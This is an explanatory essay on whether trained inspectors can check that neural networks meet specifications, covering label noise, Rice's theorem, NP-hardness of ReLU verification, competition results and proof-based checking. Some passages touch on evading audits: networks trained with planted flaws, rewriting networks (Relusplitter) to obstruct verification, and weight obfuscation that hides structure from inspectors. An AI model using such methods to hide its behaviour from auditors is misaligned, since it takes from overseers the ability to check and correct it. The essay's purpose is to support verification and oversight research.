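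The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions. They then found a variable, and swapping its values changed the tens digit much as a carry would. But the map had combined two unrelated directions in the model's activations. One separates sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and moving along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten.

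When the researchers removed both directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently adds without them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The label for "carries digits" is therefore "does not match" if only rotations are allowed, and "matches" if a slightly larger class of maps is allowed. The removal test supports "does not match" for the variable found with the larger class. *Parasite Features* also proves that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can produce such false matches.

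Another reply is to require that a match hold on inputs not used to find the map. In the experiment with names, the random network failed this test when the new sentences contained only new names, while the trained network passed. Geiger, Harding and Icard support the requirement because people usually want an explanation so they can predict what a system will do in new situations. For example, someone who believes that a child solves the equality task with the two-step algorithm expects the child to succeed with arrows as well as faces. But new inputs of the same kind are not always enough. *Parasite Features* also describes a map trained to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. The map's swaps still had a strong effect on sentences not used in training.

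To reduce the problem, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable its own separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. The paper acknowledges that these measures do not eliminate the problem.

One can also accept that a network has several valid descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which some map passes the tests, because even a strange map gives a way to control the network. They add that not every true statement of this kind explains much. Their position suits an auditor who wants to know whether some intervention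 will steer the network, but not one who wants to rule out a forbidden procedure, because under the permissive definition nearly every network that solves the task would implement that procedure too.

An auditor can restore a definite answer by fixing the permitted maps, the test inputs and the level of agreement that counts as a match. "Some rotation gives at least 95% agreement on these 10,000 swaps" is either true or false of a given network, though it may be hard to tell which, since failing to find a suitable rotation doesn't prove that none exists. But another auditor can make different choices, and the words "carries digits" don't imply either set.

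### Networks with planted flaws

Even when the specification is definite, someone has to label the training examples. If nobody can compute whether a large network matches the specification, researchers can build examples whose labels they already know. They train some networks to have a particular flaw, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and train others without it. Some of the models that check networks are trained on collections like this.

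A few of these labels may be wrong, because the training may fail to install the flaw, or an ordinary network may have the flaw by accident. A more serious risk is that the planted flaws differ from natural ones. For example, the earlier toy specification requires that a network never output 1 on an input above 200. If every planted violation makes a network output 1 at $x = 255$, and all the other training networks satisfy the specification, then an inspector that checks only whether the output at 255 is 1 gets every training example right. But the network with $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -128$, $v_1 = -1$, $c = 83$ and the other six weights at zero outputs 1 on every input up to and including 210, and 0 on every input above that. It violates the specification at the ten inputs from 201 to 210, but the inspector passes it because its output at 255 is 0.

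Every label in this example is correct. The examples simply come from a different population than the networks that the inspector will judge.

### When wrong labels do no lasting harm

Labels can also be wrong at random. Devroye and colleagues treat this in an exercise called "A lying teacher". The teacher reports a true label of 0 as 1 with probability $p$, and a true label of 1 as 0 with probability $q$. Both probabilities are below one half, and neither depends on the observation. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the true label is 1, the probability that the reported label is 1 is

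$$\eta'(x) = p + (1 - p - q)\,\eta(x).$$

In the symmetric case, $p = q$, this gives

$$\eta'(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2p)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The factor $1 - 2p$ is positive, so $\eta'$ exceeds one half exactly when $\eta$ does. The best classifier for the reported labels is therefore also the best for the true labels. A learner whose estimate of $\eta'$ converges will approach the Bayes error even though it never sees a reliable label, provided $\eta'(X)$ is almost never exactly one half.

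If $p$ and $q$ differ, the classifier that is best for the reported labels has an error on the true labels of at most

$$L^*\left(1 + \frac{2|p - q|}{1 - 2\max(p, q)}\right).$$

For example, the bound is 0.10 when $L^* = 0.05$, $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$. When $L^* = 0$, it is zero whatever $p$ and $q$ are. Random mistakes of this kind therefore don't increase the eventual error of an inspector that has the full weights and a precise specification.

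Wrong labels make learning slower, and the inspector has to take a majority vote among several neighbours' labels instead of copying one. If 20% of labels are wrong, the majority of five independent labels for the same network is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong about 0.04% of the time.

### When wrong labels depend on the network

Voting works only if labellers label each network correctly more often than not. In practice, they tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find, so they are more likely to mislabel some networks than others.

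Suppose a labeller tests each toy network on 20 of the 55 relevant inputs, chosen afresh at random each time, and reports "matches" if none of them gives the output 1. As before, such a test misses the one bad input of the network with $c = -126$ about 64% of the time. Changing $c$ to −125 gives the network two bad inputs, 254 and 255, and the chance of missing both is

$$\frac{35}{55} \times \frac{34}{54} \approx 0.40.$$

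A universally consistent rule approaches the best classifier for the labels it receives. As labels accumulate, the inspector will learn to reject the network with two bad inputs, because most of that network's labels are right, and to pass the network with one bad input, because most of that network's labels are wrong. It becomes more accurate than its labeller on the first network but less accurate on the second, where the labeller catches the bad input 36% of the time.

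More generally, let $e(x)$ be the probability that the label for network $x$ is wrong. If the specification is precise, the inspector has the full weights, and $e(X)$ is almost never exactly one half, the inspector's error tends to

$$\mathbf{P}\{e(X) > \tfrac{1}{2}\}.$$

The limit is zero if labels are wrong 20% of the time for every network, but 2% if they are always right except on one rare type of network that makes up 2% of the population and is always mislabelled. The second case can be a serious failure even though 98% of the labels are correct. If 5% of networks violate the specification and all the mislabelled networks are violations, the false-pass rate is 40%. This inspector would appear to make no mistakes if it were scored against labels from the same labellers.

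Knowing how the labels go wrong can solve the problem. In the toy case, a failed test is never mistaken, because the network did output 1 on a forbidden input. An inspector that uses this fact can reject a network once an identical network has failed a single test, rather than relying on the majority of labels. It could not have learned to do this from the labels alone.

### Learning the labellers' conventions

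When a specification is ambiguous, a disputed label isn't a labeling error, because there is no agreed correct answer. Suppose that 70% of the labels for "carries digits" come from people who allow only rotations, and the rest from people who also allow the extra linear step. On networks like Llama 3.1 8B, where the two methods disagree, about 70% of the labels will be "does not match". The Bayes error on those networks is 0.3 even for an inspector that sees all the weights, and a universally consistent rule will learn to answer "does not match". If the proportions were reversed, it would learn to answer "matches" for the same networks. More examples would make the inspector reproduce the majority's convention more accurately, but they can't show whether a specification about carrying digits should allow the extra linear step.

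## What limits come from computation?

Even when a clear specification gives every network one correct verdict, an inspector still has to compute it. No algorithm can compute the correct verdict for every program. For networks of a fixed size, an algorithm always exists, but every known one takes impractically long on some networks. These limits apply to both hand-written and learned checkers, and more training examples do not remove them. However, they concern the worst case, and a learned inspector can still avoid all false passes if it must support each "matches" verdict with a proof that a simpler program checks.

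### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which are those that either all computable functions have or none have.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it violates the toy specification by outputting 1 on an input above 200. Take any program $P$ and write a second program $Q$ that ignores its input, runs $P$, and then outputs 1. If $P$ stops, $Q$ violates the specification. If $P$ runs forever, $Q$ never outputs anything and so satisfies it. We could therefore find out whether $P$ stops by checking $Q$. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

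The theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes. It does not cover structural properties, such as having at most 100 internal states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. It therefore applies to behavioural specifications but not mechanistic ones, which may be easy or hard to check for other reasons.

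The proof also needs programs that might run forever. A toy network always finishes after the same few steps, and it has only 256 possible inputs. A language model with fixed numerical precision and a limit on input length also has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a computer could run them all. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that AI systems cannot be certified, but accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to such models. It applies to idealised versions with unlimited working memory. But nobody can run $10^{470}$ prompts, so a practical checker needs a shortcut.

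### Why checking a network can be hard

Sometimes a shortcut avoids running the network on every input. In the toy network with $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -128$, $v_1 = 1$, $c = -127$ and the other weights at zero, the first hidden unit lies between 73 and 127 for all inputs from 201 to 255. The final sum therefore lies between −54 and 0, so the output is always 0. This single calculation, called *interval bound propagation*, replaces 55 separate runs.

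Tracking only the range of each unit works less well when units depend on one another. If the second hidden unit has the same incoming weights as the first, $v_2$ is set to −1, and $c$ is changed to −1, the two units cancel and the sum is −1 on every input. But the calculation has to allow for $h_1 = 127$ together with $h_2 = 73$, which would make the sum 53. Splitting the inputs into shorter ranges helps, but the bound proves the output is 0 only for ranges of at most two inputs, so the proof needs 28 ranges, which is not much better than 55 runs.

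No known method avoids these difficulties on all networks, and there is good reason to think none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks, which are built like the toy ones. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the specification, and the evidence is that input. The problem is NP-complete because one can also translate every other problem in NP into it. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with network size would therefore solve all of them quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

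One such translation starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $v$ variables that satisfy all $m$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Let each input $x_i$ be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

1. For the clause above, a hidden unit computes $\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. When all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The other clauses get similar units.
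2. For each variable, two more units compute $\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)$. This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.
3. One output adds up the clause units, and another adds up the terms for the variables.

Both outputs are zero exactly when the inputs are true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Checking the specification "at least one output is always positive" therefore solves 3-SAT. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations of true-or-false values. Networks of this kind are test problems at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

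### What exact verifiers can handle

Each hidden unit is either active or inactive. Once an exact verifier fixes which units are active, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find any violation. But $k$ units have $2^k$ possible combinations. Reluplex reduced the work by postponing these case splits as long as possible, though *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that it can still take exponential time in the worst case. The best current tools first compute bounds somewhat tighter than the intervals above, then split cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

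Verification works much better than the worst case suggests. One standard set of problems uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, which gives about $10^{90}$ combinations. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The VNN-COMP competition now allows about two minutes for each. α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026 and settled 3,164 problems, finding violations in 1,182 and proving that there were none in the other 1,982. Vibecheck, which its developers built largely by having AI write the code, came second with 3,108.

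The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the questions about it were narrow, such as whether small changes to the pixels of one picture could change its classification. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had only two or three layers. Some quite small networks also remain difficult to check. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN left about 5% of the checks unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, and 14% of those on the worst network.

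How long a check takes also depends on how the network is written down. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A developer could do the same to obstruct an audit.

The tools can also give wrong results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by checking the code that runs, but its largest networks have 170,000 weights.

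*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends checks of this kind to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model's next word stays the same when its internal representation of a given input changes slightly. At first, it certified some cases in which random trials and deliberate attacks had found a change. Raising the multiplier on a safety margin from 1.5 to 2 removed all of these errors in 450 tests but lowered the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% in the main comparison. The certificates are not guaranteed to be right, because the margin is supported by tests rather than a proof.

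### Can a checker be sound, complete and fast?

A checker is *sound* if it never gives a false pass, and *complete* if it never gives a false alarm. Agarwal argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means that running time grows at most polynomially with network size. Any two of these are possible. Exact verifiers are sound and complete but can be slow. Interval bounds are sound and fast, but they raise false alarms if the checker answers "does not match" whenever they are inconclusive. A checker that always answers "matches" is complete and fast, but it is useless because it never detects a mismatch.

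Agarwal gives two separate reasons. The first is that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, which is convincing if P ≠ NP. The second is statistical. A fast checker can run the network on only a limited number of inputs, and a network that violates the specification may behave the same on all of those inputs as one that satisfies it.

In Agarwal's example, a network takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when $x > \theta$. It must output 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means $\theta \leq 0.05$. A network with $\theta = 0.04$ satisfies the specification and one with $\theta = 0.06$ does not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

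To measure the damage, Agarwal lets the limit on $\theta$ vary:

1. The checker's $n$ test inputs divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $n + 1$ gaps, so at least one gap has a width of $1/(n+1)$ or more.
2. Put the limit in the middle of that gap. All networks with $\theta$ inside the gap give the same answers on the test inputs, but half of them violate the specification.
3. A sound checker therefore has to reject them all. It wrongly rejects the satisfying half, which covers a range of $\theta$ at least this wide:

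$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

The range is 0.05 for nine test inputs and 0.0005 for 999.

### Running a network or reading it

The statistical argument is weaker than it looks, even for a checker that can only run the network. In step 2, the limit depends on the test inputs, but a checker that already knows the limit is 0.05 can test $x = 0.05$. The output is 1 exactly when $\theta < 0.05$, so one run settles every case except $\theta = 0.05$. A checker can also choose each input based on earlier outputs. By halving the remaining range each time, it can locate $\theta$ to within 1/1,024 in ten runs, while the formula for ten fixed inputs gives a gap of at least 1/22.

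The argument fails for an inspector with access to the weights. The threshold $\theta$ is a weight, so the inspector can compare it with 0.05 without running the network. A checker, as Agarwal defines it, receives the network, but the proof assumes that two networks with the same answers on the test inputs must get the same verdict. That assumption holds only for a checker with *query access*, which can choose inputs and see outputs but nothing else.

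Extending Agarwal's proof to checkers that read a network's weights would be very hard. Agarwal maintains that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, but such a checker could then solve the NP-complete verification problem for ReLU networks quickly, so it would be sound, complete and fast. A statistical theorem that ruled out these checkers would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which Agarwal's short argument about untested inputs does not do.

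Agarwal also offers an experiment as confirmation. A small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was meant to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds could certify this for up to 49% of that region but not for 64% or more. The experiment shows that a single pass of interval bounds is imprecise, but a better method would give an exact answer. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most

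$$1 + 32 + \binom{32}{2} = 529$$

pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. Checking the corners is sound, complete and quick. The worst cases need many inputs as well as many units, as in the translation of 3-SAT.

Query access is still the right model for an outside auditor who cannot see the weights, and it might also describe an inspector who can see them if they are disguised well enough. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of *obfuscation* is possible, which would scramble a program so that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. Reading network weights scrambled this way would reveal little more than running the network. The researcher proposes avoiding this problem by watching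 the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This concern is about what weights could hide in the worst case, and whether ordinary training produces anything so opaque is a separate question.

### Finite systems and arguments against alignment

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the remaining limits apply to real, finite networks as well as to idealised machines, and presents the result as a sharper form of Agarwal's. For one fixed finite system, exhaustive search can always decide whether it satisfies a specification. But for some specifications the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, about $10^{44}$ by Gumbau Mezquita's figure, but far too many to search. For all finite systems together, the problem is undecidable.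 This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure.

The undecidability matters less for inspection than it may seem, because an inspector judges one network at a time and need not prove that a property holds on every possible finite machine. The PSPACE result does concern single systems, but only for the hardest specifications in a very expressive logical language. Gumbau Mezquita notes that other specifications may be easy.

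Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying program will keep a property after its next change. In this account, rechecking after each change is not enough, because the new version is already acting before the check is finished. This is a problem for systems that rewrite themselves while running, but developers who produce each new version separately can have it inspected before anyone uses it.

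Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses Agarwal's theorems as part of a broader argument that alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as people intend, can't be solved once and for all. Großmann adds a recent result that checking even simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results, which don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to check. They therefore support only the conclusion that no general procedure can certify every system. They leave open whether an inspector could certify a particular company's chatbot against a particular limit on payments.

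The difficulty also depends on whether the specification tolerates violations and, if so, how rare they must be. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which Großmann also cites, claims that checking safety remains hard even with a non-zero tolerance for error. If auditors can draw inputs at random from those the network will meet in use, 459 runs without a violation are enough to conclude, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of inputs cause one. For a tolerance of one in a billion, they would need about 4.6 billion such runs.

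### A learned model proposes and a simple program checks

Finding a proof that a network satisfies its specification can be very hard, but checking a finished proof is much more routine. A learned model could instead propose the proof, leaving a small conventional program to check every step. The combined inspector answers "matches" only if the proof is valid, so a mistaken or even deceptive model can at worst cause a false alarm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about AI-written proofs for software, arguing that it does not matter if the models "hallucinate nonsense" because the proof checker will reject it.

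If the checking program is correct, this inspector never gives a false pass, whatever population the networks come from and however few examples the learned model has seen. The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to how often the model finds a proof. On an unfamiliar population it may rarely find one, which leads to more false alarms. The checker needs an exact statement of the specification, so the method doesn't help when the specification is known only through labelled examples.

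A learned model could shorten the proof for the toy network with two cancelling units. Splitting the inputs into ranges gives a proof with 28 parts. If a model detects that the two units have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, it can propose a much shorter proof in which the units cancel, so the sum is −1 on every input. The checker then only has to compare a few weights.

Some conventional verifiers already produce proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes one that records its case splits as a tree and gives an arithmetical reason why each final branch contains no violation. The checker goes through the tree and repeats the arithmetic. A claimed violation needs no such proof, because anyone can run the network on that input. The first checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could itself contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker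 for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version that has formal guarantees.

The main obstacle is the length of the proofs. If every satisfying network had a proof of polynomial length, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has short evidence. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ, but this has not been proved. If they do differ, some satisfying networks have no short proof, and even a perfect proof-finder would have to leave them uncertified. Proofs are already very long in practice. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened them by 37% to 82% on average, but increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs that no violation exists, and its organisers describe this as a longer-term goal.

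### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The proof about cancelling units is short because it uses a fact about how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 of them to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They aimed to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy with as little computation as possible.

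The researchers studied the weights and found that the models give much more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. Because attention takes a weighted average over the four numbers, a model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers each, is also right on the more varied inputs that combine them. One proof therefore checks only the simple inputs, whose number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation of how the models work. For instance, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case within that group.

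| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check the simple inputs (cubic) | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation (sub-cubic) | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

If the specification requires an accuracy of at least 90%, the cubic proof would certify a typical model with about four million times less computation than running the model on every input. The sub-cubic proof would wrongly flag the same model as violating the specification.

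*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. For an inspector, it is equally useful that the explanation serves only as a hint, so a poor one leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one. Two auditors who disagree about which algorithm a network implements can therefore still accept the same proof about its behaviour. The paper also lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

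These models have a single layer and perform a very simple task, and Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle to extending the approach beyond them. Every explanation leaves out small parts of the network that look like noise. A proof has to assume that the errors from these omissions combine in the worst possible way, and over several steps the assumed error can become far larger than the real one. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1 could add up to 10, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is usually around 1. In some of the researchers' attempts, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero.

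One response is to give up strict proof and use estimates instead. ARC is developing estimates that treat the unexplained parts as independent unless someone has identified structure that connects them. For one simple type of network, its method estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. But the method's accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights. A trained network's errors might not be independent, so the estimate could produce a false pass, which a proof could not.

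### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have recently become much better at writing long proofs, at least for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years; the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

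Such a proof guarantees only what it states. For example, it might rule out memory errors, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and for inputs up to a set size.

Even if this approach succeeds for software, large neural networks may be harder to verify. Programmers divide software into functions with names and purposes, and a proof can follow those divisions. A network's weights have no such labeled divisions, so a model used to prove something about them has to find the structure first. A short proof exists only if training has produced enough structure.

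## How do inductive biases change the picture?

The proofs of the no-free-lunch theorems either pick a bad labeling from all possible ones or average over all of them. In practice, learners encounter some labelings more often than others. They also have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes them prefer some labelings of unseen cases over others. Common neural networks have a strong bias towards simple functions, which suits many kinds of everyday data. The same bias would help an inspector if "matches the specification" were a simple function of a network's weights, but nobody has shown this for the specifications people most want to check.

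### Two biases

Inspection involves two rounds of learning. Developers first train the networks to be inspected, and the inductive bias of their training process makes some networks far more likely than others. The inspector then learns from labelled networks, and its own inductive bias determines how it labels networks it has not seen.

The bias of the training process affects how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, while the inspector's bias affects how the verdict depends on the network's weights. The two biases are easy to confuse because the inspector is usually a neural network as well.

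Every network in the toy population built from 4.3 billion coin tosses computes one of two very simple functions. One outputs 0 everywhere, and the other outputs 1 only at 255. Even a training process that strongly favoured simple functions could have produced all these networks. Yet the 1-nearest-neighbour inspector was wrong about 48% of the time, because it is biased towards giving networks with similar weights the same label. Another inspector could be restricted to rules that compare a single weight with a cutoff. There are about 5,000 such rules for ten 8-bit weights, so by the earlier formula for a finite list of candidates, about 1,300 examples would bring its error down to 1% with 99% probability.

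### Random labels cannot be compressed

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but most strings do not, because there are far more strings than short programs. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

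Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected this fact to learning. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the observations $X$, and the sender wants to transmit the labels $Y$. The sender can transmit a classifier $p$ that gives a probability to each label, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. A label that the classifier considers likely costs few bits, and an unlikely one costs many. For $n$ labels, this gives

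$$K(Y \mid X) \leq \frac{n\,\mathrm{CE}(p)}{\ln 2} + K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c.$$

Here $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels from the observations, $K(p)$ is the complexity of the classifier, and $c$ is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The *cross-entropy* $\mathrm{CE}(p)$ is the average of $-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$. It is zero for a classifier that is certain and always right, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for one that gives each label probability $1/2$.

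If the labels come from coin tosses, they almost certainly have no short description, so a short classifier must have a high cross-entropy. This is the Kolmogorov-style no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues call Theorem 3.1. Let $B(p)$ stand for the last three terms in the formula above, which are the cost of sending the classifier itself (the constant $c$ may be slightly larger here). For $n$ random labels from $C$ classes, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier satisfies

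$$\mathrm{CE}(p) \geq \ln C - \frac{B(p) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}\,\ln 2.$$

If a million networks are labelled by coin tosses, the theorem implies that, ignoring $c$, an inspector with a complexity of 10,000 bits has a cross-entropy of at least 0.686 with 99% probability, which is at best barely better than guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this result covers the training examples themselves, so an inspector that short can't even fit the coin tosses it was trained on. An inspector of several million bits could memorise them all, and the theorem sets no useful limit on its cross-entropy.

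Conversely, if a 10,000-bit inspector fits a million labels much better than this, the labels almost certainly did not come from coin tosses.

### A guarantee for short inspectors

The same idea bounds how much worse an inspector can do on new networks than on its examples. Before seeing any examples, we assign every classifier $h$ a share $P(h)$, so that the shares add up to at most 1. For a single classifier, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on $n$ examples by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. We choose $t$ for each classifier so that this bound equals $\delta P(h)$. The chance that at least one classifier's true error exceeds its error on the examples by more than its $t$ is then at most $\delta$.

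Goldblum and colleagues give each classifier a share of at least $2^{-K_p(h)}$, where $K_p(h)$ is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that makes the shares add up correctly. It is at most $K(h) + 2\log_2 K(h)$. Write $\hat{L}_n(h)$ for the classifier's error on the examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$L(h) \leq \hat{L}_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

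For an inspector of 10,000 bits, a million examples and 99% confidence, the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.693 + 4.6}{2{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.059.$$

An inspector that is wrong on 2% of its examples would therefore be wrong on at most 8% of new networks. This holds for every population, as long as the examples and the new networks are drawn independently from it. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so a huge inspector can have a good guarantee if a short program can reproduce it. Without such compression, an inspector with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe. The bound on its gap would be about 2.4, which is useless because an error probability never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.06 would take about 1.5 billion examples.

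This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the bound doesn't guarantee that any short inspector will fit the examples. On the bad distributions in the proof of Theorem 7.1, with many points and many examples, every short inspector would be wrong about nearly half of its examples, so the bound would be correct but unhelpful.

### Do real data have short descriptions?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are nothing like coin tosses. They first used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets. To keep the networks' descriptions short, they let training adjust only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers and then rounded them. On most of the tabular datasets, the compressed labels took far less space than a plain list of the labels. The same was true of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

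The program for one of their image networks, including the decompression code but not the weights, took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, which is twice the length of the hypothetical inspector above.

They also trained a small convolutional network on data that had nothing to do with images, such as records of airline delays, by turning each column of a table into a pixel. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. That assumption made no sense here, but the network still predicted well, and the bound was close to its actual error on new cases. A preference for short descriptions can therefore explain most of the network's success, even though it was designed for a completely different kind of data.

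Further experiments directly measured the bias of language models toward simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from small formulas, such as $(2 + i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the size of the smallest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and larger versions of the model had a stronger bias toward simple sequences.

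GPT-3 had seen a great deal of structured text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. These also produced simple patterns more often than chance would, but on longer sequences the effect was tiny. Random sequences of 100 binary symbols had an average complexity of 98.4, compared with 98.0 for sequences from untrained models and between 46 and 61 for those from trained models, depending on model size. The 0.4 difference is highly statistically significant, but nearly all of the preference for simplicity in this test came from training.

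One learner can also cover a wide range of problems by choosing among many methods. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 withheld examples to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new cases would, with 99% probability, exceed its error on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. An auditor could likewise test many inspector designs with little risk of picking one that only looked good by luck, though this doesn't ensure that any of the designs is good.

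Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about which biases to build into models. They acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world datasets are like, and that their findings may not hold for every such dataset. None of their datasets consisted of network weights labeled by whether the network meets a specification.

### Where the simplicity bias comes from

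In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplicity bias causes networks to generalise. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, such functions. They drew random weights for a network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

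Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability that a random network computed a particular function. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, which cancels this effect, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. By contrast, nearly all functions picked at random would be close to the maximum complexity.

The researchers weakened this bias in networks whose units use the S-shaped function tanh by drawing larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average one, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The researchers then trained networks with the stronger and weaker biases on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple,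 and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the examples, did no better than chance at any level of complexity.

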